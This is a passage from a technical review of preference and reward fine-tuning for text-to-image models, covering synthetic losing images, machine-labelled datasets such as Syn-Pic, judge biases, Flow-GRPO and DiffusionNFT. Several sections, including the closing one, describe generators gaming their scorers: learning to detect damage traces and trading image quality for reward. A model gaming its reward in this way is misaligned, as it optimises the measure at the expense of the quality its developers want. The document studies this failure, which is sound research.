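| Random deletion | 0.671 | 5.371 | 0.505 | 27.28 |
| Important elements removed or generalised | 0.720 | 5.414 | 0.485 | 27.25 |
| Uglier description | 0.749 | 5.248 | 0.476 | 27.51 |

Random deletion changed the content most and gave the best GenEval score. The uglier descriptions lowered the aesthetic score most and gave the best HPS v2 result. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, but the check is quick, and a developer can run it before training. On SDXL, an equal mix of random deletion and uglier descriptions came close to the best result on both kinds of measure.

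More heavily damaged images do not always make better losing examples. In *SUDO*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the winning images from Pick-a-Pic v2 and tried three ways of making a worse image for each caption. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an equal mixture of the Diffusion-DPO loss and the ordinary denoising loss.

| Worse image | PickScore | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
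| None (original model) | 20.57 | 0.326 | −0.15 |
| None (supervised fine-tuning) | 21.10 | 0.338 | 0.45 |
| Blurred copy | 20.80 | 0.332 | 0.04 |
| Copy with two of its 64 tiles swapped | 20.85 | 0.327 | 0.24 |
| Unrelated image from the training set | 21.23 | 0.348 | 0.71 |

Blurring and swapping tiles did worse than plain fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues conclude that badly degraded images are harmful, but swapping two tiles leaves most of an image intact. Another explanation is that these faults differ from the generator's own. Stable Diffusion rarely produces an image with two tiles swapped, so learning to avoid this doesn't help and may displace more useful learning. RealAlign's repainted regions, by contrast, contain the kinds of mistakes that image generators make.

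The unrelated image is usually a good picture with the wrong caption, so the comparison trains the model to match the prompt, much as false captions do. Creating this pair takes no extra work. However, the mismatch is obvious, while an edited caption can test a single detail. Peng and colleagues also warn that the method may fail with a very small training set because it contains few unrelated images.

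None of these methods can teach taste directly. A flawless portrait in warm light is not a damaged version of one in cool light, so an automatic edit can't show which one people would choose. The evidence is mixed on how much this hurts results. TDPO and TKTO fell far behind on HPS v2, but DDSPO with uglier prompts raised SDXL's HPS v2 score from 27.89 to 28.78, and a version of DDSPO that used Pick-a-Pic's human labels reached only 29.09. Much of what HPS v2 measures may be general visual quality that most people agree on. Human judges have compared only the labelled version of DDSPO with Diffusion-DPO, preferring DDSPO 42.9% of the time and Diffusion-DPO 36.0%, with the rest tied.

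### When the generator learns to detect the damage

A generator can lower its loss by detecting traces of the damage process instead of learning why the damaged image is worse. Repainting may leave a faint seam or an unusual texture around the edited region. Most generators also work on compressed images, and a repainted copy has been compressed one more time than the original photograph. If the model raises its error whenever it detects such a trace, its loss falls but its images don't improve.

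False captions carry a similar risk. The paper that introduced TDPO and TKTO acknowledges that its language model sometimes writes less fluent captions, so the generator could learn to respond badly to awkward wording while still ignoring the number of trees.

As a precaution, the developer can put the good half of each pair through the same process as the bad half, for example by repainting a small patch of background in the photograph or having the language model rephrase the true caption without changing its meaning. The developer can also keep a test set whose bad examples were made with a different tool. If the tuned model's implicit reward ranks pairs from the training tool correctly but fails on pairs from the other tool, the model has probably learned the training tool's traces.

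The published experiments give some indirect evidence against this problem. RealAlign's second stage raised the DeQA score of newly generated images, which recognising seams could not have achieved. In DDSPO, only the reference model receives the damaged prompt, not the model being tuned. The variant that needs fewer resources also removes damaged images, and it kept most of the improvement on GenEval and all of it on T2I-CompBench.

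## Letting trained models label the images

A scorer such as PickScore can compare two undamaged images, so it can label differences in taste that no automatic edit can produce. Researchers call labels from a trained model "AI feedback." Collecting them takes hours of computing instead of months of human work, so a developer can build a new dataset whenever a better generator appears. How far the labels can be trusted depends on the scorer's training data and how closely the new images resemble the images in it.

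### How Syn-Pic works

Karthik and colleagues named their dataset Syn-Pic. They built it and trained on it in six steps:

1. Take the 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2, without the images or human labels.
2. Generate one image per prompt with each of four models: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. This gives 232,000 images.
3. Score every image with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2.1, MPS and VQAScore.
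4. For each prompt, count how many times each image beats another one, according to each scorer.
5. Rank the four images by their share of wins.
6. Tune a generator on the ranked images with RankDPO, an extension of Diffusion-DPO.

VQAScore, the only one of the five not trained on human comparisons, uses a vision-language model to estimate the probability that the prompt fits the image.

The scorers use different scales, so averaging their raw scores would let some count more than others. Syn-Pic uses only the order in which each scorer places the images. With $n$ scorers and $k$ images, an image that wins $C_i$ comparisons gets the score

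$$\phi_i = \frac{C_i}{n(k-1)}$$

Suppose the scorers compare four images, A to D. Each scorer makes six comparisons, and an image can win up to three of them.

| Image | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | MPS | ImageReward | VQAScore | Total wins | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 0.87 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.60 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.20 |

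Image D might be an ugly picture that contains everything the prompt asked for. VQAScore ranks it first, but the other four models' rankings outweigh that, so a developer who cares mainly about prompt following may want to give VQAScore more weight.

Counting wins gives the same order as averaging each image's rank, the method *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) uses to combine scorers for inpainting. The paper also suggests a way to find weak scorers, which is to train a separate model on each scorer's labels and check whether the scorer gives that model high scores. Some scorers failed this test, and the paper dropped them from later analyses.

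### Giving the best image more weight

Four ranked images make six pairs, and ordinary Diffusion-DPO would treat them all alike. RankDPO borrows a weighting scheme from research on search engines, where the top results matter most. Write $\tau_i$ for an image's rank, with 1 for the best. Its gain and discount are

$$G_i = 2^{\phi_i} - 1, \qquad D_i = \log(1 + \tau_i)$$

and the weight of a pair is

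$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D_i} - \frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

The loss is a weighted sum of Diffusion-DPO losses. With $r_i$ for the implicit reward of image $i$, and the sum running over pairs in which $i$ ranks above $j$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RankDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)\Big]$$

With natural logarithms, the example gives these weights:

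| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/discount | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| A and B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| B and D | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| B and C | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| C and D | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The three pairs that include A carry 87% of the total weight, and the pair A and D counts about 50 times as much as the pair C and D. Scorers therefore do little harm if they put C and D in the wrong order, but much more if they are wrong about which image is best.

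### Results for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Karthik and colleagues tested prompt following with GenEval and DPG-Bench, a set of prompts averaging 67 words. For DPG-Bench, a vision model answers questions about each image, and the DSG score is the percentage of answers that match the prompt. Q-Align, another trained model, rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

| Measure | SDXL | SDXL with RankDPO | SD3 Medium | SD3 Medium with RankDPO |
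|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, two objects | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GenEval, position | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| DPG-Bench, DSG score | 74.65 | 79.26 | 85.54 | 86.78 |
| DPG-Bench, VQAScore | 84.33 | 87.52 | 90.58 | 90.99 |
| DPG-Bench, Q-Align | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The VQAScore row is weak evidence because VQAScore also helped label the training images. The GenEval and DSG results don't have this problem. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium gained less than SDXL on most measures, but any gain is notable because its developers had already tuned it on 3 million human preferences.

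People also compared images for 450 DPG-Bench prompts on prompt match and visual quality. They chose images from SDXL tuned with RankDPO more often than images from either the original SDXL or the version tuned with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. This comparison did not include Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

### Better images or better labels?

To find out what the labels contribute, Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on several versions of the data. One version used random labels, apparently attached to Syn-Pic images.

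| Images | Labels | DSG score | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| Syn-Pic | Random | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | Human | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Syn-Pic | HPS v2.1 | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| Syn-Pic | Five scorers | 78.84 | 0.81 |

Replacing random labels with the five scorers' labels on the same Syn-Pic images adds 3.18 points to the DSG score, about three quarters of the total 4.19-point gain.

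The other 1.01 points can't come from information in the labels. It is tempting to credit them to the newer images, but the loss gives a reason for caution. If a coin toss decides which image wins, a pair whose implicit rewards differ by $g$ has an average loss of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-g)$$

This is lowest at $g = 0$, where training starts. Random labels therefore don't consistently push the model towards either image, and imitating both never lowers the loss. The gain could be a side effect of the extra training or a chance difference between runs. It is best treated as a rough measure of how much the DSG score can change when the labels are useless.

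The Pick-a-Pic row is harder to interpret because it combines older, smaller images with human choices, while the last two rows combine newer images with machine labels. Karthik and colleagues take the higher scores on Syn-Pic as evidence that image quality matters. But the scorers may also have labelled more consistently than Pick-a-Pic's users, or given more weight to prompt match. Separating these explanations would take two more runs, one with machine labels on the Pick-a-Pic images and one with human labels on the Syn-Pic images.

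Without those runs, the table doesn't show that machines label better than people. The DeDPO experiments did hold the images fixed, and in them SDXL did about as well with mostly uncorrected machine labels as with human ones, or slightly worse.

In another run, Karthik and colleagues replaced the four generators with SDXL alone, making several images per prompt from different random seeds. RankDPO reached a DSG score of 78.40, compared with 79.26 for the full dataset, so most of the gain in prompt following didn't require images from other models. The Q-Align score for visual quality was only 0.74, compared with 0.81 for the full dataset, and random labels on images from all four generators also gave 0.74. The large gain in visual quality therefore seems to need both varied images and a scorer that can pick out the better ones.

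The choice of loss mattered less. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning images gave a DSG score of 76.56, Diffusion-DPO gave 78.84, adding the gain weights gave 79.15, and the full RankDPO loss gave 79.26. *ViPO* (2026) found a similar pattern with Poly-DPO, a modified loss. On Pick-a-Pic v2, Poly-DPO beat Diffusion-DPO on GenEval by 6.87 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.32 for SDXL, but the modification became unnecessary with cleaner data.

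Rankings may still be worth using. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces the weighted pairs with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to a whole list. The probability of a ranking is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{r_j}}$$

where image 1 is the best. Each factor is the chance of choosing the next image from those that remain. The resulting method, Diffusion-LPO, beat pairwise versions of DPO on visual quality and preference measures.

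### Does the dataset really cost $200?

Karthik and colleagues report a cost of $185.60 for generating the images, or 0.08 cents each, and under $20 for labelling them. They also report that the two steps together took ten days on one A100 GPU, or the equivalent spread over several. At a total of $205.60, those 240 GPU hours would cost about 86 cents each.

The two figures are consistent only if the developer can rent an A100 that cheaply. At $2 an hour the dataset would cost $480, and at $4 it would cost $960. Training took eight GPUs another 16 hours, which adds about $110 at the lowest of these prices. Even the highest estimate is far below the roughly $50,000 for human labels.

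Processing all the Syn-Pic images with a larger judge, OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4o, would have cost over $450, more than twenty times as much as running the five scorers.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can judge an image from written instructions, so a developer can specify what counts as better. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, used GPT-4 Vision in this way to build an early large dataset called VisionPrefer. (They are a different team from the one behind HPS v2.)

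They started with 179,000 prompts, including some that GPT-4 Vision had rewritten to remove stock phrases. One such phrase, the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski, appeared in about 15% of the original user prompts. They generated four images per prompt with randomly chosen generators and guidance scales. GPT-4 Vision then rated each image for prompt match, beauty, fidelity and harmlessness, and explained each rating. Averaging the four ratings gave 1.2 million preferences.

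GPT-4 Vision agreed with people on close to 70% of image pairs from two older datasets, which is within the range of agreement between human annotators. It agreed with people more often when it rated each image and the researchers compared the ratings than when it chose between two images directly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, made the labels less accurate and less consistent.

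Wu and colleagues also trained a scorer, VP-Score, on these machine labels, and it was almost as accurate as HPS v2, which learned from human choices. VP-Score agreed with people on 66.3% of ImageReward's test pairs, 79.4% of HPDv2's and 67.1% of Pick-a-Pic's, compared with 65.7%, 83.3% and 67.4% for HPS v2.

The harmlessness rating also had a clear effect. When Wu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different scorers and gave each version unsafe prompts, a filter flagged 4.4% of images from the version tuned with VP-Score, 21.1% with HPS v2 and 22.3% with PickScore.

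The human comparison is less convincing. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on VisionPrefer won or tied more than half of its comparisons with versions trained on human-labelled datasets. Because ties count, a model could do this while losing more often than it wins.

### How well newer judges agree with people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,000 pairs of images from strong generators, including GPT-Image and Imagen 4. Three professional annotators compared the images in each pair. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of annotators.

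| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |

ImageReward and VQAScore, two of the five scorers that Syn-Pic uses, do little better than chance here. Hu and colleagues conclude that such scorers are no longer reliable for difficult prompts and the newest generators.

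The annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time, but the way Hu and colleagues selected the pairs exaggerates the gap between people and models. They removed pairs on which nine models almost always gave the same answer, and then pairs on which people disagreed. About half of the annotated pairs remained. A developer's own pairs will usually include more that are easy for models and more on which people disagree.

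Judges also agreed with people less often when both images came from the same generator, by up to 12 percentage points across the benchmark's tasks. This matters for methods that build pairs from a single model, such as the SDXL-only version of Syn-Pic.

A relatively small model can be a good judge. *RationalRewards* (2026) introduces an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning before giving scores. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2* and two other tests, it beat the open reward models and Gemini 2.5 Flash and came close to GPT-5. It was trained on explanations tied to known preferences, so it also depends on earlier labels.

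### Biases that a second judge may share

When a model judges two images together, its choice can depend on their order. *TASTE* (2026) tested six open vision-language models on pairs of graphic designs that professional designers had compared. When the images were swapped, the models chose the same position again in 44% to 87% of pairs. Their accuracy was 51% to 54%, partly because a choice based only on position is right about half the time.

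A common remedy is to show each pair in both orders and keep it only if the same image wins twice. For Qwen3-VL-4B in *TASTE*, this would discard 78% of the pairs and raise accuracy from 53% to only 63%. For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, it would discard 46% and raise accuracy from 54% to only 57%.

Keeping only the decisions that agree across both image orders can also discard good labels. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested this check on prompts about particular cultures. For one judge, it separated good decisions from bad ones. For a larger judge from the same family, which had almost no order bias, it mostly discarded good decisions. Agreement with a weaker judge didn't help, because both judges favoured the same position. Scoring images separately, as in VisionPrefer, avoids order effects.

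Other biases come from the people who labelled a scorer's training data. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited 40 attributes in 100 portraits, one at a time, and scored the resulting 16,000 images. PickScore, MPS, HPS v2.1 and HPSv3 all favoured attractive faces. The paper attributes this bias to preference training, because several of these scorers started from CLIP, which did not show the same bias.

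Three of those four scorers labelled Syn-Pic, so a vote would reinforce this bias instead of cancelling it. If five scorers were each right 65% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 76% of the time. Real scorers share training data, starting networks and human tastes, so they make some of the same mistakes and voting helps less. In Syn-Pic, using all five scorers instead of HPS v2.1 alone raised the DSG score by 0.80 points but slightly lowered visual quality.

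Every scorer in a panel may miss the same faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used scorers for beauty, preference and prompt match all failed to penalise structural artifacts. That study optimised the scores directly during training, but a scorer that misses a malformed object will also miss it when labelling pairs.

### The human labels upstream

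Syn-Pic arguably only moves the human labels to an earlier stage. The $200 estimate leaves out the 1.37 million human choices used to train the original PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2, which would cost $68,000 at 5 cents each. General vision-language models depend less directly on image comparisons, though their training usually involves some human feedback too.

A developer who can download the scorers still saves annotation work. Scorers trained on one set of human choices can label any number of new images, for any number of generators, without more work from the original annotators. The results support reusing old human judgements, but they don't show that a developer could have done without them.

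Developers of frontier models still pay for new human preference labels or collect them from volunteers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, a public site where people compare generators. The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. This scorer doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows its prompt, so the developers added separate scores for missing content and unwanted additions.

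### When an old scorer meets a new generator

Reusing old labels is most reliable when the new images have faults like those in the scorer's training images and the developer wants to improve a quality that the annotators considered. For example, HPS v2 is a reasonable choice for making images more attractive but a poor one for generating the right number of objects, because its annotators considered how well images matched the prompt mainly to break ties.

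*HPSv3++* (2026) tested what happens when the generator changes. Its developers made six images per prompt with Qwen-Image, a newer generator that was not in HPSv3's training data. Annotators compared pairs of these images for beauty and, separately, for prompt following. The developers then discarded every label that both HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B contradicted, which removed 28% of the beauty labels and 34% of the prompt-following labels.

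HPSv3 agreed with 74.5% of the remaining beauty labels and 73.3% of the remaining prompt-following labels, slightly below its 76.9% on its own dataset. But the filter had removed only labels that HPSv3 contradicted. If the test pairs went through the same filter, HPSv3 agreed with about 53% of the original beauty labels and 48% of the original prompt-following labels, no better than guessing. Some of the discarded labels were probably careless, and images from one good generator can be hard for anyone to rank, so the scorer's age may not fully explain the low agreement.

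Training on new human labels raised the accuracy of a version of HPSv3 with a newer base model from 67.2% to 74.7% for beauty and from 67.4% to 79.8% for prompt following. A second stage, which added unlabelled images from four generators, raised these to 79.1% and 88.1%. When the developers tuned one version of Qwen-Image directly with the old scorer and another with the new one, people preferred the second version's images 77.5% of the time.

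The study also suggests a warning sign that needs no labels. A scorer tends to give similar scores to all images for a prompt when its training data covered their generator poorly. Among images for the same prompt, HPSv3's scores had a standard deviation of 2.79 for Qwen-Image and 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. After training on the new labels, the spread doubled to 5.63 for Qwen-Image and barely changed for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A narrow spread can also mean that the images are similar, so this check can't replace human judgement.

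It is more reliable to have people label a small random sample of the new pairs. If the scorer agrees with them on about 70% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points, small enough to tell a useful scorer from one that is no better than chance. At the 23 cents per usable pair estimated earlier, the sample would cost about $46.

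## Training directly on a score

A scorer that can label pairs can also train a generator without pairs. The generator makes an image, the scorer gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Most current methods generate new images throughout training, so the data doesn't go out of date as the generator improves. But generating so many images also makes it more likely that training will reward some that the scorer overrates.

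### Earlier methods

Researchers had tried three approaches by 2023. Reward-weighted fine-tuning, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to text-to-image models that year, is ordinary denoising training in which high-scoring images are weighted more heavily. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has no term that pushes the model away from low-scoring images. Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO, which HERO uses, treat each denoising step as a decision and also learn from low scores, but Chen and colleagues note that these methods often struggle as the number of prompts grows. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp instead pass the gradient of the score back through the sampler. This works well, but the score has to be differentiable, which rules out simple checks such as counting objects. Long sampling runs also use too much memory and make gradients explode, so these methods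 can tune only the low-noise steps.

### The Flow-GRPO algorithm

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method from language modelling that judges each output against others for the same prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow-matching models. (They are a different team from the one behind *Alignment of Diffusion Models*.) Training repeats six steps:

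1. Take a prompt and generate a group of 24 images with the current model, using a random sampler. Keep every intermediate image.
2. Score each finished image.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage, $A_i$.
4. For each stored denoising step, compute the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$. This is the step's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated the image.
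5. Adjust the weights to increase the objective below.
6. Generate new images with the updated model.

For $G$ images with $T$ denoising steps each, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Training raises the probability of steps that led to above-average images and lowers it for the others. Clipping removes any benefit from moving a ratio further once it is more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction that raises the objective, which limits how much one batch can change the model. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

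Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes, the group has four images, and the score falls by 0.25 for each missing giraffe. The scores below have a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

| Giraffes in the image | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.61 |

The images with three giraffes are wrong but still get a small positive advantage because they score above the group average. If all four images had three giraffes, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from them.

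Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences. Scores of 0.74, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76 give the lowest and highest images advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, even though a reward model's scores could easily differ that much by chance. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, reduce this problem by generating a group of images for each prompt before training. They keep only prompts whose highest and lowest scores are far enough apart. (They are not the team that built ImageReward.)

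### Adding randomness to a flow model

Flow-matching models normally generate images deterministically, so the starting noise determines every later step. GRPO trains a model by making steps more or less likely, which requires the steps to be random. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the deterministic sampler with a random one that, in theory, produces the same distribution of images at every noise level. DanceGRPO, which appeared the same month, makes the same change, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) explains.

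Let $v$ be the model's predicted direction and $h$ the size of a step towards the finished image. The deterministic step is $x_{t-h} = x_t - hv$. The random step is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - hv - \frac{h\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v\big) + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

where $z$ is fresh noise and $a$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the current image, as substituting $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and $v = \epsilon - x_0$ shows. The random step therefore removes a little more of the old noise and adds new noise in its place.

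For example, with $t = 0.5$, $h = 0.1$ and $a = 0.7$ (the value Liu and colleagues chose), a deterministic step would reduce the noise from 0.5 to 0.4. The random step reduces it by a further 0.049, to 0.351, and adds fresh noise of strength 0.221. The two noises are independent, so their combined strength is $\sqrt{0.351^2 + 0.221^2} \approx 0.415$, slightly above the target of 0.4. Smaller steps reduce this error. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) mentions two later samplers, CPS and Precise, that follow the original flow more closely when there are few steps.

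Each random step draws from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. For the same reason, the penalty is just the squared difference between the two models' predicted directions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level and step size.

Liu and colleagues found that 40 random steps produced images that looked the same as those from the deterministic sampler, while 10 steps caused colour drift and blurred details. They trained on the 10-step images anyway, because GRPO only has to rank images within a group, and all of them have similar flaws. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. After training, the model generates images with its usual 40 steps.

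### Scores from rules

For some requests, a program can check whether the image is right. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of rule-based check on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

- **Objects:** A detector finds the objects in the image. For counting prompts, the score is $1 - |n - n^*|/n^*$, where $n$ is the number found and $n^*$ the number requested. For colour and position, the image gets part of the score for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or arrangement.
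- **Text:** Text-recognition software reads the words in the image. The score is $1 - d/L$, or zero if that is negative, where $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text and $L$ is its length. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75.

Neither rule needs preference labels. Training on the object rule raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, and training on the text rule raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Training on 60 types of object also raised a model's score on 20 other types, from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects got better at drawing five or six, though its accuracy rose from 0.13 to only 0.48.

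Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested how much of the GenEval gain the original model could already achieve with more attempts. They generated 32 images per prompt with each model and accepted only images with exactly the requested number of objects. The official rule also accepts images with extra objects, which account for 13% of the original model's images. The last column below shows how many attempts the original model needs to have the same chance of at least one success as the tuned model has in a single attempt.

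| Skill | Original success rate | After Flow-GRPO | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 5 |
| Two objects with different colours | 37% | 79% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 94% | More than 128 |

For most skills, training mainly made the model produce on its first attempt what it could already produce within several. Generating eight images with the original model and choosing the best one with the same detector recovered 90% of the gain on the first five skills. This requires no training, but it means generating eight images for every one kept. Spatial relations were different, because on 31 relation prompts the original model failed all 32 attempts at each, while the tuned model succeeded on 93% of its attempts.

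Rules can give wrong results even for the things they check. For example, when prompted with "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which the detector rejects because it classifies the toy as a teddy bear. Simple rules also can't measure whether a portrait is flattering or a landscape is well composed.

### Scores from reward models

For these qualities, developers usually need a reward model. Liu and colleagues used PickScore, and training raised the model's average PickScore on held-out prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. The training loop contains no preference pairs, but PickScore was trained on human choices. In *Diffusion-APO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a lack of mature open reward models holds back this kind of training for video.

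A reward model can learn from ratings of single images instead of preference pairs. Xu and colleagues asked annotators to rate images from 1 to 5 for qualities such as lighting, texture and freedom from artifacts, then trained a vision-language model to predict the ratings. The model's score is the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives a 60% chance to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4.

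They also trained a reward model on pairs of images from the same group of generators, and report that tuning with the model trained on single images gave better images with fewer artifacts. Their evidence is a set of sample images. The annotators also followed different instructions, since those comparing pairs had to prioritize how well the images matched the prompt, so the label format may not explain the difference.

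The finished system combines separate rewards for prompt match, beauty and portraits. In a public arena where users vote between anonymous images, the tuned model was rated 1193, compared with 1115 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the tuned model should win about 61% of direct comparisons. This is stronger evidence than a higher PickScore, because people who had no part in training judged the images. But the method only removes the need for pairwise comparisons, and still relies on human ratings.

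### DiffusionNFT and faster methods

DiffusionNFT (NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning) needs only the finished images and their scores, whereas Flow-GRPO has to store whole sampling runs and use a random sampler. Like *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, which several of the same developers worked on, DiffusionNFT learns from both good and bad examples.

It first converts each raw score $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

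$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R - \text{group mean}}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where $Z$ is a scaling constant. It then adds noise to the image, as in pretraining, and minimises

$$r\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2$$

Here $v = \epsilon - x_0$ is the usual flow-matching target. The two predictions are $v^{+} = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}})$ and $v^{-} = v_{\mathrm{old}} - \beta(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}})$, where $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ comes from the model that generated the image and $\beta$ controls the size of the update.

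Setting the derivative to zero shows what the loss does. For a single noisy image, it is lowest when

$$v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

With $\beta = 1$, an image with $r = 1$ pulls the prediction to the target, as ordinary fine-tuning would. An image with $r = 0.5$ leaves the prediction where it was, and one with $r = 0$ pushes it equally far in the opposite direction. Training averages these effects over many images and noise levels. It needs the low-reward images, since the reward collapsed almost immediately when Zheng and colleagues removed the second half of the loss.

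Like Diffusion-DPO, DiffusionNFT adds noise to finished images instead of using the intermediate images the model actually produced. Zheng and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps training consistent with pretraining. The finished images are also recent outputs of the model, which avoids part of the mismatch in Diffusion-DPO.

On GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in elapsed time. It also trained the model to work without classifier-free guidance, although the original model scored only 0.24 without it.

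*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) also trains with the pretraining loss, multiplied by each image's advantage. It reports training up to 34 times faster than Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. Newer work extends these methods to other generators. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to models that predict an average direction over a longer stretch of the path, and *FewStepRL* (2026) tunes generators that need only a few steps.

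Gains from a weak starting point can be misleading. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 for 50 steps, and the model's reward rose faster than with Flow-GRPO. Its ImageReward score, which was not used in training, rose from −0.54 to −0.18. But Liu and colleagues measured 0.87 for the untuned model on the same prompts. The starting score of −0.54 is close to what Zheng and colleagues found without guidance, so the tuned model may still be worse than the original with guidance.

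### What reward hacking looks like

Liu and colleagues trained models with and without the penalty for diverging from the reference model, then tested them on DrawBench, a general set of prompts. DeQA rates technical quality.

| Training score | Penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Object rule | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
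| | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rule | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the model trained on the object rule got the objects right but produced much worse images. Both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval, so that score alone would not have shown the drop in quality.

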